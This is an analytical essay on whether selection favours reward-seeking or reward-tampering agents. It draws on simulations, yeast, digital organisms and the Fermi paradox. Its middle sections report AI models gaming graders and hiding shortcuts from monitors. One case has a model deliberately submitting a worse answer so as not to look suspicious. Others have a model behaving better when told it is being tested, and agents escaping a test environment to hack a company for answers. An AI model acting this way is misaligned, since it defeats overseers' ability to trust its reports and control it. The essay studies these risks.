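Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with pits that drained 10 units of energy from an agent, as much as it gets from ten meals. In all five runs in which the agents survived, they evolved an attraction to the pits. Much of the food lay near the pits, so agents attracted to them found food, although many agents also died there.

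Seeking resources also carried risks. Predators with the widest mouths, which could catch prey most easily, often evolved a negative reward for eating. In one run with such predators, their reward weights for eating and for seeing prey were high just before the prey population collapsed and the predators died out. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the negative reward for eating may have kept other predator populations from destroying their food supply. They did not test this separately, but it is a plausible exception to the idea that the agents that seek resources most strongly always win.

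Extra food had made life easier in the first study, where nothing could eat the well-fed agents, but it did not here. When food grew back 20% faster, there were more predators and slightly fewer prey, and extinctions were so common that Kanagawa and Doya needed 13 runs to get five they could use. Selection continued despite the abundance because more food for the prey also meant more food for the predators.

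### A population that collected useless coins

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, rewarded agents for collecting useless coins and then made the coins increasingly easy to get. The agents live for up to 200 seconds of simulated time, feed on plants and need a second agent to reproduce. They start with a reward of 1 for each child and 0.3 for each unit of food, and a penalty of 1 for dying before the end of their natural lifespan. They also get 0.3 for each coin they pick up. Coins do nothing for an agent, and collecting them takes time and energy it could have used for eating or mating.

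At first, 10 coins fell into the world every 10 seconds, and every population survived that rate. In separate tests with agents that could not learn or evolve, up to 30 coins per 10 seconds did no harm, while 50 or more always killed the population. In the main experiment the supply rose steadily, reaching either 107 or 150 coins per 10 seconds by the halfway point.

Bailey switched three processes on and off. "Evolution" means changes in inherited body traits, such as size and lifespan, but not in rewards. "Learning" means that agents keep improving their behaviour during the experiment. "Reward updating" means that mothers pass on changed rewards to their children. A mother compares the reward she has received from each source with an inherited expectation for her age. For example, her child gets a slightly higher weight for coins if they have brought her more reward than expected, and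 a slightly lower weight if they have brought her less.

| Evolution | Learning | Reward updating | Survived slower rise | Survived faster rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| on | off | off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| off | on | off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| on | on | off | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| off | on | on | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| on | on | on | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

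All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. Learning only delayed extinction, from about 5,000 to 7,900 seconds on average when the supply rose quickly. Learners could in principle have done better without any change in their rewards, because an agent that collected fewer coins might have lived longer, had more children and received more reward in total. Bailey notes that the populations collapsed before the agents learned this.

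These populations had no rivals and failed because their members starved and had too few children. The experiment therefore supports the idea that an appetite for something useless can ruin the agents that have it, but it doesn't show one type outcompeting another. The effect also depended on the supply of coins, since the same appetite did no harm at 10 coins and was fatal at 60.

Where rewards could change, the weight for coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03 in the surviving populations, while the weights for food and children hardly changed. This result was not obvious, because the updating rule does not depend on survival. Mothers who collected unusually many coins passed on a higher weight for them, and in some lineages the weight rose at first. But these mothers had fewer children on average, so most of the changes that entered the population came from mothers who had collected fewer coins.

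Bailey's agents also share a single policy, the program that turns what an agent senses into actions, and train it together. An agent with a high weight for coins therefore doesn't chase them more eagerly than its neighbours. Its weight affects behaviour only by slightly influencing how the shared policy is trained. Bailey compares this to a majority vote. In the argument about inward-turning agents, each agent instead acts on its own rewards and bears the consequences. Kanagawa and Doya's simulations are closer to this because every agent has its own network.

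Body evolution helped or harmed the populations depending on how fast the coins increased. With all three processes on and a fast rise in coins, every population died, perhaps because harmful mutations took effect before the rewards could adjust. With a slower rise, the agents evolved to about half their original maximum weight, with shorter lives and earlier reproduction. They formed the largest populations in the study and by the end were collecting nearly all the coins, so a population can keep up a useless pursuit on a large scale once it can survive doing so.

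Bailey also gave the coins direct effects on the agents. When picking one up gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the weight for coins rose to its maximum of 1 in all 12 runs and the weight for ordinary food fell. When coins were mildly poisonous and their supply rose slowly, the weight for coins fell to about 0.01 and 9 of 12 populations survived. When coins were strongly poisonous and their supply rose fast, none of the 12 survived, so selection can remove a harmful reward only if the population lasts long enough.

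Reward updating could create a new way to tamper. If agents learned to collect more than their mothers had expected, the weights would rise, and later generations would get more reward for the same behaviour. Bailey looked for this in populations with a constant supply of coins and found no systematic rise. The demands of survival may have prevented it, since more of one activity usually means less of another. Bailey regards the question as open and thinks a more complex world might offer more opportunities for tampering.

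### Language models in survival games

The agents described so far start with no prior knowledge, not even that they can die. Language models are trained on a lot of text about hunger, death and competition, so they might act more like the far-sighted agents described in theory.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed several models on a grid with scattered energy sources. An agent uses 2 units of energy per step when it moves and 1 when it stays put, gains 50 from an energy source, uses 150 to make a new agent, and dies when it runs out. The models received these rules but no goal, and they still gathered energy and reproduced.

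In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food in sight. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while the two Claude models never did. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's rate to 17%. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always went when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 always went, even through the poison.

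GPT-4o's aggression mostly disappeared when the model was told, in one added sentence, that it was a game. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the aggression may reflect a real survival instinct. It seems at least as plausible that the model was only continuing a familiar kind of story. Its behaviour would then be expected to change when the kind of story changed, whereas a drive to survive should not depend much on one sentence.

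Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit of 60, they mostly stayed where they were, which looks like turning inward. GPT-4o agents kept exploring. But no agent could reproduce at the limit, so more energy would not have led to more offspring, and staying still also used the least energy. Without the limit, the agents that kept exploring might have left more descendants, or they might have wasted their energy.

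*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) tests five small language models that use energy to think. They spend energy on every word fragment they generate, with larger models spending more, and earn it by answering exam questions. A model that runs out becomes inactive unless another donates some. When the models were told to maximize their own energy, the three smallest earned more than they spent and stayed active for all 30 rounds in all five runs. The two largest earned about half of what they spent, or less, and lasted 14 and 5 rounds on average.

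Part of the difference arose because the experiment deducted energy at a higher rate for larger models. When the rate was uniform, all five survived, though the two largest still used the most energy. Long reasoning is an inward use of energy, though not an inward goal, and here it had to bring in at least as much energy as it consumed, like any other activity.

When the models were instead told to maximize the group's total energy, they gave energy away, mostly to revive the two largest models, which stayed active longer as a result. One of the small models used 29% of its turns to donate and ran out of energy in two of the five runs. An agent that can't support itself may therefore survive on donations from others, though this may leave the donors short of energy.

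Neither study can show how selection affects rewards. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, a new agent runs on the same model as its parent, and in Hansen and colleagues' world, agents don't reproduce. The agents inherit no reward function that could vary, and they have no reward signal to tamper with. The studies do provide evidence of how particular models respond to being told about energy and death, though those responses vary widely with the model and the wording.

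### A world with both kinds of agent

None of these studies put agents that can reward themselves in the same world as foragers that can't. Kanagawa and Doya's agents are rewarded for movement but also search for food, and Bailey's agents collect coins that lie outside them. Metoyer's agents had a button they could use to reward themselves, but they didn't have to eat and left no descendants.

Kanagawa and Doya's first world would be a good place to start. Each agent could have one extra action, pressing an internal button, and the reward would become

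w<sub>food</sub> × n + 0.01 × w<sub>act</sub> × |a| + w<sub>self</sub> × b,

where b is 1 if the agent presses the button and 0 if it does not. Pressing would bring no energy. Half of the first generation would have a positive w<sub>self</sub>, and the other half would have the same button but with w<sub>self</sub> fixed at zero. The two halves would then differ only in whether the button is rewarding, and not in how many actions they have to learn about. They would compete for the same food, and the experimenter would record each type's share of both the agents and the energy.

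Experiments should also run each type of agent alone. If the self-rewarding agents died out even then, as Bailey's coin collectors did, competition would not be needed to explain their disappearance. If they survived alone but dwindled among foragers, they would have been outcompeted in the sense the argument requires.

Experimenters could also compare a button that takes up the agent's whole turn with one that it can press while moving and eating. With the first button, every press uses a step that the agent could have spent getting food. With the second, an ideal agent would press constantly and forage as well as before, so the two types of agent should do about equally well. Real learners might still do worse, because a large constant reward could make the occasional reward for food harder to learn from.

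The weight w<sub>self</sub> could also mutate between generations. Selection might then push it below zero, so that agents were born disliking their own button. In that case, selection would have produced the remedy that Metoyer applied by hand, a penalty for each press. Mutation would also turn some foragers' children into button-pressers. The experimenter could vary how often this happened and compare the final shares with the predictions of the replicator equation and the conversion model.

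Newborn learners can't learn from their own experience that death ends reward, because each dies only once. Kanagawa and Doya's agents also discount the future, so that a reward about 690 steps away counts half as much as one now, although they live about 6,300 steps on average. Such agents would probably press the button and starve. This would confirm that short-sighted tamperers lose, but it would be little evidence about the far-sighted reward-seekers in Ring and Orseau's theory.

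A second version of the experiment would therefore need agents that can plan and predict what would kill them. The simplest design would give them an accurate model of the world, including their own deaths, and vary how heavily they discount the future. The agents could also be language models. Some would be told to keep a score as high as possible and could write to it directly, while others would be told to gather energy. All would use energy to compute, and those with enough could use it to make copies of themselves, which would inherit their instructions and notes.

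The theory predicts that the patient tamperers would work to stay alive, but not whether they would gather enough energy to keep pace with the foragers. That would probably depend on whether agents can rob one another, so the experiment should include worlds with and without robbery.

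## Cheating, and what selection actually rewards

Premise 3 is that resources determine which agents persist and leave copies. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulated worlds this was true by design. Elsewhere, an agent may persist because others feed it or because it did well in a test. Cheats, which get a reward or benefit without doing what normally earns it, help show which of these matters, because whether they spread depends on what selection favors.

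An agent can cheat by faking its own reward, as a drug user does, by free-riding on others' work, or by faking the score somebody uses to decide whether to keep it. Sometimes one act does two of these at once. When Africa and Ting let language models grade themselves, a false grade was both the model's reward and the score that shaped its next version.

### Drugs, striped rods and beer bottles

Most animals don't know how to fake their own reward, though they may do it by accident when they come across a drug. Tomasik expects selection to remove the problem if the drug is common enough. Animals that find the drug very rewarding neglect other things and leave fewer offspring, so after many generations most of the population finds it less rewarding.

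Animals also have more general protections. One is boredom. Without it, an animal that learns from reward might keep returning to a single source of reward until it died of thirst. The tenth meal of the day adds little to fitness, so it makes sense that it brings little pleasure. A second protection is that animals can't choose their beliefs. An animal running from a predator would feel better if it believed it was resting on a beach, but Tomasik points out that its brain has no wiring that would let it decide to believe this. Humans can choose their beliefs to some extent, for example by joining a cult that they expect to change what they believe.

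Natural rewards can also misfire when an animal meets a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that exaggerates the thing the animal evolved to look for. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on their parent's bill to get food. In 1950 Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass with small bumps resembles a female's wing cases. Ants attacked one male while it was on a bottle.

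The chicks' taste for striped rods does them no harm, since gull colonies contain no striped rods, and selection can't act against a weakness that nothing exploits. Beer bottles do harm the beetles, but they have not been around for long, so selection has had little time to act.

Chemists first isolated morphine only about eight human generations ago, which is little time for selection to act. Suppose one person in a thousand inherits an indifference to a drug and leaves 1% more offspring as a result. If children simply copied their parents' type, the indifferent type would take about 690 generations to reach half of the population, or some 17,000 years at 25 years per generation. With a 10% advantage, it would take about 72 generations, or 1,800 years.

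Alcohol is older, and some people carry a gene variant that makes the body turn it into an unpleasant by-product more quickly. Carriers have a lower risk of alcohol dependence. The variant is common in East Asia, and one hypothesis is that it spread there after people began to farm and ferment rice. The timing is roughly right, but the variant may have spread for some other reason.

Premise 3 more or less holds here. The drug takes up time and energy that an animal needs for food and offspring, so selection works against the habit, given enough time. But this sort of selection removes the response to one drug at a time, not the ability to discover new ones. An AI lineage might pass through 690 generations much faster than humans would, though a capable system could also invent false rewards much faster than nature supplies them.

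### Yeast that live on their neighbours' sugar

Brewer's yeast can grow on table sugar, but it first has to break the sugar down with an enzyme that works outside the cell. Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden reported in 2009 that a cell captures only about 1% of the simple sugars it produces this way, and the rest drifts off to its neighbours. The enzyme is therefore a public good, meaning that cells benefit from it whether or not they make it. A strain without the gene for the enzyme saves the resources needed to make it and lives on the simple sugars that other cells release.

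Gore and colleagues explained the outcome with a small model. Let f be the share of cooperators, which make the enzyme, and c the cost of making it. A cooperator then grows at the rate

(0.01 + 0.99f)<sup>0.15</sup> − c,

and a cheat grows at the rate

(0.99f)<sup>0.15</sup>.

The 0.01 is the sugar that a cooperator keeps for itself. The exponent of 0.15 means that a first trace of sugar speeds up growth a great deal, while more sugar adds less and less. With a cost of 0.01, the growth rates are:

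| Share of cooperators | Growth of a cooperator | Growth of a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.546 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 50% | 0.893 | 0.900 |
| 90% | 0.974 | 0.983 |

Cooperators do better when they are rare, because sugar is scarce and the 1% that each keeps outweighs the burden of making the enzyme. When they are common, there is plenty of sugar for everyone and the cheats do better. The population therefore settles at about 10% cooperators. Gore and colleagues found that the two types coexisted in their cultures, whichever started out rare.

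If growth rose in direct proportion to sugar, a cooperator's advantage would be 0.01 − c however common cooperators were. At any cost c above 0.01, cheats would therefore spread until no cooperators remained to feed them.

Coexistence also slows growth. At 10% cooperators, both types grow at about 0.71, compared with 0.99 in a population made up only of cooperators. In 2013 Alvaro Sanchez and Gore found that mixed populations grew to about the same size as populations of pure cooperators but were more likely to collapse under stress. When they suddenly began diluting the cultures more heavily each day, the pure cooperators survived, while the mixed populations tended to collapse because too few cells were left that could break down sugar.

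How well a yeast cell multiplies still depends on the resources it gets, but it doesn't have to produce them itself. An inward-turning AI system could similarly persist on electricity that others pay for. Such a system would be safest if there were few like it, or if they cost almost nothing to support. But the owner of a data centre can switch off a machine that does no work, whereas a yeast cell can't stop its sugar from drifting away.

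### Programs that stopped copying themselves in a test

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves inside a simulated world, with occasional random changes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects stories about such systems, including one from the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to study evolution in a population whose members could not evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

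The speed of copying stayed constant for a while, as intended, but then started to rise again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the organisms had evolved to respond to those numbers by not copying themselves. This made them look harmless in the test, but they copied themselves faster than their parents in the main world.

Ofria next gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main world. This helped, but the organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performs them half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow in the test, and it can then be fast in the main world. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking each lineage's copying speed in the main world and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

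The programs had no desires and didn't know they were being tested. Mutations produced varied behaviour, and the test removed fast copiers only if they were fast during the test. In selection by score, a test result or training reward decides which agents persist and multiply, rather than the resources they hold. Ofria's world combined this kind of selection with competition to copy quickly, so the programs that spread were those that passed the test and copied quickly outside it.

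### Wild animals or bred ones

Developers and customers do much of the selecting among today's AI systems, but Hendrycks thinks competition will still favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they have any selfish intent. A company under pressure might tell its AI system not to get caught breaking the law, instead of not to break it. That system would have every option a law-abiding rival has, plus some illegal ones, so it would often earn more. Other companies would then have to copy it or lose business. Hendrycks expects that, over many generations, the most influential systems will be deceptive and seek power.

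In their reply, *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have selected many kinds of dogs for meekness and obedience, and people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Only the fittest leave offspring in this harsh competition, yet it has produced docile dogs such as cocker spaniels. Hendrycks thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance, whereas Boudry and Friederich think it is the most important distinction for predicting whether the winners will be selfish.

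Their test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction, and current AI systems meet it. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. Engineers plan the improvements, make large jumps and borrow ideas from rival lineages, rather than relying mainly on small random changes passed from parent to child.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could select them for how well they kill, much as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. Domestication can also end, as it does when animals escape, choose their own mates and go feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time would be very dangerous. They add that selection might not be blind even then, because intelligent systems could plan their successors.

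The comparison with dogs weakens premise 3 considerably. A popular AI system can run in millions of copies without owning anything, because the company that runs it owns the computers and decides how many to give it. The company needs resources, but the system only needs to be what the company and its customers want. If they want a system that only answers questions, selection will favour such a system.

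However, breeders can select only for what they observe. Boudry and Friederich discuss the objection that a system that understood the selection criteria could hide its faults. They reply that this argument threatens to be circular, because a system would need to be selfish already to have a reason to hide anything. To count as natural selection, the deception would also have to build up over many generations without the developers noticing and stopping it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

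Ofria's organisms are a problem for the first half of this reply. They evolved over many generations to hide their speed because the test deleted those that showed it, although they were not selfish in any psychological sense. The second half holds up better, since Ofria noticed, found the cause and eventually fixed it. The organisms were also competing to copy themselves, which domesticated AI systems are not. Still, training could create a similar conflict, because it rewards high scores on tasks while developers try to remove any system they see cheating to get them.

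### Doing whatever gets a system selected

If scores decide which systems persist, training might produce systems that care about scores. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls this fitness-seeking, a family of motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluations. One fitness-seeker might want a high reward for its current task, another might want training to reinforce each of its actions, and a third might want developers to deploy it, whatever its reward.

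A system that seeks reward for its present task has an inward goal in the sense that matters to premise 1, because it seeks a signal. It may still do a lot of work, since work is often the easiest way to get the signal. It will also cheat where cheating scores better. Selection by score therefore doesn't remove such a system the way competition for resources would remove an idle agent.

Redwood Research considers such systems safer in several ways than an AI system that secretly plans to take over. They are usually easy to satisfy, because the developer gives up almost nothing by granting a high reward. They don't naturally work together, since a system that cares only about its own current reward would report a misbehaving copy of itself if doing so increased that reward. They also tend to be easy to notice, because they can't wait years for their reward. The exception is a system that wants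 to be the one doing the work throughout deployment. It has a reason to hide its own misbehaviour and that of its copies, and it would be harder to satisfy.

Fitness-seekers are still dangerous. The most immediate risk is work that only looks good, because a fitness-seeker tries hard where somebody can check the result, and much safety research is hard to check. Its motives might also change during deployment if one copy adopted a more ambitious goal and passed it on through shared notes. Outsiders could bribe it because it takes so little to satisfy. A vastly more capable fitness-seeker might eventually find that taking control by force was the most reliable way to get its reward, which Bengio and colleagues also fear from a reward-seeker.

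Redwood Research suggests that developers could give a fitness-seeker most of what it wants in advance, as long as it appears to cooperate. It might then have less reason to cheat or rebel. Redwood Research describes this analysis as speculative.

There is some evidence that training pushes systems in this direction. A well-behaved model and one that only wants to please its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking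 an explicit promise to be honest.

Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a separate comparison, a model that other researchers had trained to exploit loopholes shifted towards what the grader supposedly rewarded by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

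This is inconclusive evidence against the view that training with reward rarely teaches a model to care about reward. The method measures how far beliefs about the grader change a model's behaviour, but it can't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The versions tested were also not the ones OpenAI released.

### Whether newer models cheat less

Developers have good commercial reasons to remove reward hacking, because customers don't want software that only appears to work. If AI systems are domesticated, cheating should become rarer from one generation to the next.

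By the most direct measure, cheating by AI agents is becoming rarer at some companies. That measure is part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of independent safety tests, and it averages how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the test, gives further results.

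| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The two Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though the models may also differ in size and purpose. Cheating rates also vary widely between companies. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs and is still on the market, so customers either don't notice the cheating or don't mind it enough to stop using the model.

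Other tests are less encouraging. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. That month, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Reward hacking had led these agents to act on the outside world to fake a score.

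Some models also seem to consider how their work will look to an observer. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested it in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 cheated less in both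 conditions, but its behaviour depended much more on whether it had been told about the test.

On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code, though peralice at first thought the grader had flagged honest work by mistake. On an ordinary programming task with a weak grader, it exploited the grader's weakness. peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how a low cheating rate on recognizable tests could overstate a model's honesty.

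Penalties can have a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. By the end, the model used 61% fewer hacking-related words, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, features of solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. If those features are a fair measure of how often the model took shortcuts, the number of undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning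 its shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention them less. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

This is close to what happened to Ofria's organisms. Training still rewarded high scores but penalized a visible sign of cheating, and it removed the sign more effectively than the cheating.

### When tampering pays

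Suppose an honest system scores 60 points on average, while one that cheats scores 100 if nobody notices and 0 if somebody does. If the chance of detection is d, cheating scores 100(1 − d) points on average, which is more than 60 whenever d is below 40%. If developers catch 90% of the cheating that a model discusses openly and 20% of the cheating it doesn't mention, open cheating averages 10 points and silent cheating averages 80. Selection then removes open cheating and favors silent cheating over honesty.

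A heavier penalty helps only up to a point. If a detected cheat loses 100 points instead of scoring 0, silent cheating is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60, the same as honesty. But if the system finds a way to cheat that developers catch only 10% of the time, cheating is worth 80 again. The penalty's effect therefore depends on how well developers can detect the best-hidden cheat the system can find. Making honest success easier also helps, since a system that could score 95 honestly would gain from cheating only if the chance of detection was below 5%, or 2.5% with the heavier penalty.

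Tampering with an internal signal can hurt a system's chances of survival, improve them or leave them unchanged, depending on whether the system keeps working and whether training uses the signal. If a deployed system sets an internal counter to its maximum and stops working, its customers will leave and its developer will replace it. If it keeps working just as well, selection will neither favour nor remove the habit, which can persist unnoticed. If training also uses the counter, as in Africa and Ting's experiment, training will reinforce the tampering even when the work is worthless.

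Customers are in some ways a better check than a grader, because they use a system for months and eventually find out whether its programs run. Ofria's last fix worked for a similar reason, since it measured the organisms in the environment where they lived. Customers are worse at noticing faults that take years to appear, and they may prefer a system that flatters them to one that is right.

All this assumes that humans decide which systems to copy. If AI systems escaped human control and had to pay for their own computers, a faked score would no longer keep them running, and premise 3 would hold in its original form. Systems that had persisted by getting high scores from a grader would then have to earn or seize resources, find somebody to support them, or disappear.

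## Withdrawing civilizations and the Fermi paradox

Premise 4 includes the claim that some lineages do not turn inward. This seems safe to assume about the people and AI systems on one planet, because they differ a great deal. But several writers have suggested that nearly every advanced civilization turns inward, as a way to explain why astronomers have never found one.

### The paradox and its time scales

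The Fermi paradox is the conflict between how easy it seems to spread through the galaxy and the absence of any sign that anyone has. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch, "Where is everybody?" Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, argued that if other intelligent beings existed in the galaxy, some would have developed space travel and settled it, including the Earth. Since they aren't here, he concluded that they probably don't exist.

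Hart imagines a species that sends ships to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Each colony later sends out ships of its own. Without pauses, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If colonists paused between voyages for about as long as a voyage takes, the crossing would take roughly twice as long. A fusion-powered ship would need to start with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which Hart considers modest.

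The galaxy is about ten billion years old, or 5,000 periods of two million years. If aliens exist but have not had time to arrive, the first spacefaring species must have appeared after nearly all of those periods had passed, and humans must have followed within a single one. Hart considers this too great a coincidence.

Even with slower ships, an older civilization would have had time to settle the galaxy. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković 2009) gives a range of one million to 100 million years for doing so. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, while the median age of Earth-like planets in the galaxy is about 6.4 billion years. A civilization with a head start of 1.9 billion years would have had 19 times as long as it needed, even at the slowest of these rates.

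The settlers could be machines. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, considers probes that copy themselves from materials they find, so their makers need to build only the first few. Suppose 100,000 societies have ever existed in the galaxy, counting colonies separately. If a tenth of them each launched one mission, and each mission reached 1% of the stars, about 100 probes should be in the solar system now. Under Wiley's most generous assumptions, there should be 100 billion. Wiley calls the result absurd and takes the absurdity as a measure of how serious the paradox is.

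### How a civilization might withdraw

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) attributes the paradox to entertainment. Like Tomasik, he starts from the fact that evolved minds follow cues of fitness rather than fitness itself. Technology can produce these cues without the fitness, and it improves faster than minds evolve resistance. Miller's examples are that watching *Friends* takes less effort than having friends, and that filming *Star Wars* is much easier than colonizing the galaxy. He calls the lure of such substitutes the Great Temptation, and suspects that most bright species gradually die out because they devote more and more to their pleasures and less to their children.

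His evidence is that the companies with the most patents in 2005 mostly made electronics, whereas the inventions of 1900 were things like cars and aeroplanes. This evidence is weak, since electronics also guide spacecraft. The mechanism is more plausible, because any species that evolved to learn from rewards could have the same weakness.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, consider direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. The most dangerous kind would require only knowledge or common materials, do its damage slowly, and make its users want to share it. Even so, they think it is unlikely to cause extinction by itself, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time and most people would rather have a varied life than press a single button. They think it could contribute to a collapse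 that began for other reasons.

The civilizations in these two accounts grow weaker as they turn inward, but the futurist John Smart expects such civilizations to grow stronger. His 2012 paper *The transcension hypothesis* proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations move into "inner space", or ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing. They end up in "a black-hole-like destination", according to the paper's abstract, which Messerly (2016) reproduces in *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"*. Smart (2021) adds in *The Goodness of the Universe* that the capacity for simulation grows along the way.

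Smart expects this everywhere by analogy with biological development. Identical twins differ in many details but pass through the same stages on the way to adulthood. Smart thinks the universe develops in a similar way, so civilizations with very different histories reach the same end.

Ćirković and Robert Bradbury proposed a less exotic kind of compact civilization in 2006. A civilization that mainly wants to process information has little use for a galactic empire, because signals between distant parts take thousands of years. It would do better in the cold outer regions of the galaxy, where computers can get rid of heat more efficiently. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, note that almost any number of civilizations could hide in the sparse halo around the galaxy if they used very little energy.

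In Scientific American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale*, the astronomer Avi Loeb imagines civilizations that seal themselves into habitats that meet their every need, because space is dangerous and natural environments are dull. Some of their members might come to believe that reality is a simulation and lock themselves into a virtual world. From outside, these civilizations would be hard to distinguish from nature, though under the laws of thermodynamics they would still produce some waste.

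Loeb's civilizations could have ordinary goals. A civilization that stays home because travel is dangerous behaves like an inward-turning one, but it might expand if travel became safe.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues hypothesize that advanced civilizations are asleep because the present universe is too warm for computing. They call this aestivation, which means sleeping through the summer.

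Erasing one bit of information takes at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. A computer can avoid erasing bits for most of its work, but it can't avoid it when it corrects errors. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to its lowest possible temperature, roughly 10<sup>30</sup> times colder, and each unit of energy will then pay for about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many erasures. The energy in the mass of the Earth alone could then power more computing than burning the whole observable universe could today.

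A patient civilization would therefore expand over a large region, gather resources, leave machines to guard them, and wait. Aestivation is not withdrawal in the sense of the other hypotheses, because the civilization still wants the resources and is only delaying their use. Sandberg and colleagues accept that some civilizations might sleep at home, but point out that this would not explain the silence, because it wouldn't stop less patient civilizations from expanding where we could see them.

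Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that the hypothesis has a flaw in its physics. Erasing a bit only moves entropy elsewhere. Waiting for the universe to cool helps only if that entropy has to go into the background radiation, and today it can go into matter instead.

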